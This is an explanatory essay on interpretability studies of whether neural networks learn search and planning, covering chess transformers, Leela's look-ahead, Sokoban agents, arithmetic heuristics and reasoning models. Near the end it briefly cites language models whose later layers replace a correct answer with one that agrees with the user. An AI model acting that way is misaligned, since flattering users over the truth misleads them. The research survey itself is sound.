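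Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an engine that combines a neural network with tree search. Its *policy network* outputs a probability for every legal move in a single run and can play without the rest of the engine.

| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
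| Leela's policy network alone | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search steps | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer can't be recalling exact positions. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. In positions from ordinary games, the overlap was 14.7%, mostly in the opening. The network was also too small to store its training data. Each estimate in that data fell into one of 128 bins and takes seven bits to record, so an uncompressed list of the estimates would take about 107 billion bits. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the network's parameters hold fewer than nine billion bits.

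These results favour general rules over stored cases, but they don't exclude search. Rating 30 legal moves and playing the best one is a search, though it looks only one move ahead. Leela's policy network doesn't do this and is about as strong, so the one-move search probably doesn't explain the playing strength. "No explicit search" means only that nobody wrote a tree search to run alongside the network. The network's layers could still be doing something similar.

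In an experiment with smaller networks that all had the same number of parameters, a four-layer network solved 40.5% of puzzles and an eight-layer network solved 79.5%, but 16 or 32 layers made little further difference. A deeper network can carry out more steps in a row. Search needs this, but so do rules that build on the results of other rules. The two-layer network also did better than the four-layer one, so depth alone can't explain the results.

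The gap between Leela with and without tree search is more informative. It is 566 Elo points, which implies that the network alone would score about 4% against the full engine. If the network does search internally, that search is a poor substitute for 400 steps of tree search.

The transformer also behaved unlike a planner in won positions. Several moves would tie for the highest estimate, so it sometimes switched between winning plans and risked a draw. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five all had an estimated chance of winning above 99%. The transformer's Lichess results therefore include a little help from a search program, but only in games the transformer was already winning.

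### Boards that never came up in training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed whole kinds of position from the same data, about 2.5 million boards that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as those with three white queens. Then they trained a network of the same size to output Stockfish's top move directly, with nothing to prevent illegal moves.

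| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the excluded kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The low agreement on shuffled starting positions is partly harmless, since many opening moves are about equally good. The last row shows a real failure. The network still made legal moves nine times out of ten on boards unlike any in its training, but it showed almost no ability to pick good ones.

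This is strong evidence that it had learned general rules for how the pieces move. Its only illegal moves in the excluded puzzles involved pinned pieces, which can't move because doing so would expose their own king. Even there, it went wrong in only four of 342 cases.

Its strategic play carried over less well. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at ordinary chess, fifth at Chess960, which uses the shuffled starting positions, and last at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Against players on Lichess, though, it was about as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect the results differ because humans also rely on familiar patterns and openings, while Stockfish calculates its moves the same way from any starting position.

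That is some evidence against a strong internal search, but it doesn't rule one out. The network might have failed on strange boards because it evaluated the positions badly, as KataGo did with rings of stones even though it searches.

### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network directly. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and each layer updates these lists. So if the network represents a future move, traces of it may be in the activations for the square where the piece will land.

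"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker network didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then mates on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves, but the network has to output only the first. If it picks the knight sacrifice because of a pattern in the current position, h4 need not affect its choice more than a typical square does.

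To test this, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*. They changed a small detail of the board so that the solution no longer worked, and ran the network on both versions. Then they reran it on the original board, but replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the correct move much less likely, the network was relying on information stored at that square.

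In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square had an average effect large enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing those on the most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to 37%. Information about the third move therefore affects the choice of the first move.

They also found a route that this information takes. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which carry information between squares. One head in a late layer often connects the third move's landing square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 18% would. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

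Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from the activations. It identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights. The interventions matter because a probe can find information that a network never uses. But an intervention alone might show that a square is important without showing what information is stored there.

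Together, these experiments are good evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions. They don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares lines. They also chose hard puzzles that the network got right, so look-ahead may matter much less in ordinary positions. The results were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move than when it landed on the same square, as it does when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

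Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to later moves and found that the activations contained information about the fifth move and, much more faintly, the seventh. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found also appeared to carry information back from these later moves when the landing squares formed the right pattern. A mechanism that works at several distances looks more like a general procedure than a stock of memorized combinations. But different heads mattered for checkmates and for other wins, so the procedure has specialised parts.

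Cruz then took 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. Each option's score seems to depend on what would happen two moves later. This goes beyond the weak sense in which every network that outputs probabilities compares options simply because its probabilities must add up to one. It is close to search, though Cruz says the experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

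The network can't be searching every possible sequence of moves. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 22 billion sequences of seven moves. If the network uses each of its 109 million parameters about once per square, it performs roughly seven billion multiplications per run, less than one per sequence. Any internal search therefore has to start with a few promising moves, and something other than search has to select them.

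### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Tree search would find any checkmate one move away, but Leela's networks sometimes miss one, as Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. In one position, a newer version gave the mating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues broke the network's computation into thousands of simpler features and tracked how they affected each candidate move. Some features responded to squares that a knight could reach, others to an opposing queen that threatened mate. In this position, the network seems to have given too much weight to a defensive consideration about one pawn.

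They also found that the computations for different candidate moves ran largely in parallel. This fits a process that scores several moves at once, using many general rules about attack and defence. Such a process could include some look-ahead, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a reliable search, even one that looks only one move ahead.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, offer the best explanation so far of how look-ahead and such blunders can occur in the same network. They applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move it would have played had it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but later layers switched to another. Using much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles* and 23,601 that the network solved.

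The network still used look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could identify the third move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of solved ones, and interventions on that move's landing square had similar but somewhat smaller effects. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The later layers seemed to favour safety, a sensible preference in most games that led to the wrong move here.

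Sandmann and colleagues tested this by adjusting the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 92.4%, up from 88.6%, though it failed some that it had solved before.

Leela's network can also estimate who is winning in a position. Sandmann and colleagues had it evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, and it rated the correct move's position as better in 97% of forgotten puzzles. A program that ran the network on both positions and compared the results would therefore nearly always have chosen correctly between the two moves, but a single run of the network doesn't make that comparison reliably.

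The 2019 prediction was about half right. Training a network to play strong chess did produce look-ahead, and possibly a narrow form of search, without anyone building it in. But the network also relies heavily on general rules, which can override the result of the look-ahead. The experiments also don't show that strong play *requires* look-ahead, as the prediction implied, because a different network might play just as well without it.

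### Planning in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), researchers trained agents on Sokoban by trial and error, without a planner or a model of the game. The agents earned points for placing boxes and finishing levels, and lost a little for every step. They still behaved like planners, and solved more levels when they had extra time before moving.

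The main agent's network has three layers, runs three times before each action, and keeps a memory between steps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the activations of a version of this network. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

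Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because something blocked the way. When they made the agent wait five steps before acting, which gave the network 15 extra runs, the routes came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely.

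Next they changed the agent's plans by altering its activations. In levels they built with a short and a long route, they marked the short route as one the agent would never use and pointed the agent towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% with random changes of similar size. The same method redirected a box in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% with random changes.

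This is much stronger evidence of planning than anyone has for Leela, because the researchers could read a whole plan, rewrite it and see the agent carry out the new one. Stored routes can't easily explain plans that change as the agent waits. The claim that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker, since it rests on examples of routes that improved.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, were more doubtful about search. They studied a similar agent on harder levels and could predict 90% of its box pushes 50 steps in advance. Changing the planned direction of a box changed its actual direction about half the time. But they found no sign that the network held several complete plans at once, and they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a plan step by step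 without generating several and choosing the best.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. Suppose a route runs into a wall and the network replaces the last few squares with a detour. It has rejected one option for another, but it might never have held two complete plans at once. This is probably search if comparing partial routes is enough, but not if search requires comparing complete plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces planning in this type of agent to parts of the network that hold paths and to *kernels*, small filters that the network applies at every square to extend those paths. Such a filter is a general rule, and applying it repeatedly can produce a plan that was not stored in advance.

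Extra time helps the agent mostly by preventing early mistakes. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, six steps of waiting raised the success rate by 4.7%, though the rate declined slightly after 16. In levels that the agent solved only after waiting, without the wait it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The agent had even learned to give itself more time to plan. At the start of some levels, it walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points with every step. Its plans were worse than usual when these circles began and improved faster than usual while they lasted. Making the agent wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions that lost fewer points for standing still than for walking, those versions stood still more often instead. A policy that looked up its next action would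 gain nothing from circling or standing still.

The plans also worked on some larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final stage, which could handle only 10 × 10 levels, with one that could handle any size. The agent then solved 64 of 484 levels that were both wider and taller, some of them three to four times the area of any training level. But in simple zigzag corridors it succeeded only on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed on wider ones, however long it waited. The procedure is therefore general, but has limits that a textbook search program wouldn't have.

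Sokoban is also the kind of task where Hubinger and colleagues' model predicts that search will be worthwhile. The agent trained on levels from a set of 900,000. Most of these levels need their own route, but the same few facts about pushing boxes apply in all of them.

### Many narrow rules

Some networks that seem to follow one general procedure combine many limited ones. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) studied how language models answer sums. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the paper found that the models use ensembles of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. One neuron, for example, promotes answers such as "5", "05" and "005". It fits two narrow rules, one for answers of that form and one for answers between 4 and 6.

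Rules like these can still produce exact answers. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 36. One rule uses the rough size of the numbers to promote every answer from 80 to 89. Another uses the final digits, 7 and 6, to promote every answer that ends in 3. 83 is the only answer that both rules promote. Neither rule can add, and no part of the model carries a digit from one column to the next.

This looks like a compromise between stored cases and general rules. Each narrow rule covers many sums, so the model needs far fewer rules than a table would need entries. But a set of rules about answers in the eighties lacks the generality of long addition, whose 200 entries work for numbers of any length. The finding is a reason not to infer a compact algorithm from good performance. It is weak evidence about whether models search, because there is no reason to compare plans when adding, and the same model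 could search on another task.

Some networks learn a general algorithm instead of a collection of heuristics. Researchers have found one in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Jenner and colleagues also point to a small transformer that learned an interpretable procedure for finding paths through trees. These networks each had one narrow task that a single algorithm could solve, whereas a language model has to do sums with whatever it has learned while predicting all sorts of text.

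Networks trained on Othello show how hard it can be to tell narrow rules from general ones. Othello players place discs on a board and turn over lines of their opponent's discs. According to research that Jenner and colleagues cite, networks trained only on lists of moves learned to keep track of the board. That goes beyond recalling earlier games, because the network has to maintain a state that the lists never describe. But a probe that reads the board from the activations can't show whether the network uses one procedure for turning discs or thousands of rules for particular squares. Neither would be search, since keeping track of the current board doesn't involve choosing between possible future moves.

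### Language models that write before they answer

Jenner and colleagues note that researchers have predicted some later tokens from a language model's activations at earlier ones, which could mean that the model plans ahead even though it produces text one token at a time. They add that this work didn't focus on whether the information about later tokens influences the current one. A model that has just produced "New" might contain traces of "York" because the two words often go together. This evidence therefore fits stored phrases as well as planning, and researchers would need interventions like those in Sokoban to distinguish them.

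Chess puzzles give a rough idea of what a general language model can do without writing out its reasoning. Ruoss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, the moves of each game as text. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles, more than AlphaZero's policy network without search (56.1%) but far fewer than their own transformer. We can't tell from that score alone how much of its success came from recalling familiar sequences and how much from applying rules or looking ahead.

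Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, have much more room to search. A network with 100 layers can do about 100 sequential steps of computation before it produces a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens and reads each one back, it can do up to 100,000. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote their paper, developers spent vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, and they thought this favoured tuned heuristics. Long written reasoning shifts some of that computation to run time.

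The gain doesn't have to come from search, though. Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91. It could search by trying pairs until it reached 7 and 13. It could apply a general rule, the quadratic formula. Or it could remember that 91 is 7 times 13. Writing out the steps helps with the first two methods, and a long solution by formula may take more text than a lucky search.

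Some written reasoning does look like search. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's changes of plan with those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned through reinforcement learning to notice and correct its own mistakes. A model that abandons one approach, tries another and keeps the better result is generating and comparing candidates, even if each step is an ordinary prediction of the next token. But the text can't establish that the written comparison decided the answer. Leela's network could find the right move in one layer and output a different move, and Sandmann and colleagues cite language models whose middle layers contain a correct answer that later layers replace, for instance with one that agrees with the user.

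Training can also turn the results of search into rules. Developers can train a model on its own successful reasoning, much as Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on the results of Stockfish's searches. A model that once had to try five approaches to a kind of problem may later go straight to the one that works. Researchers who test only the finished model would then see a rule, even though finding that rule took a lot of search.
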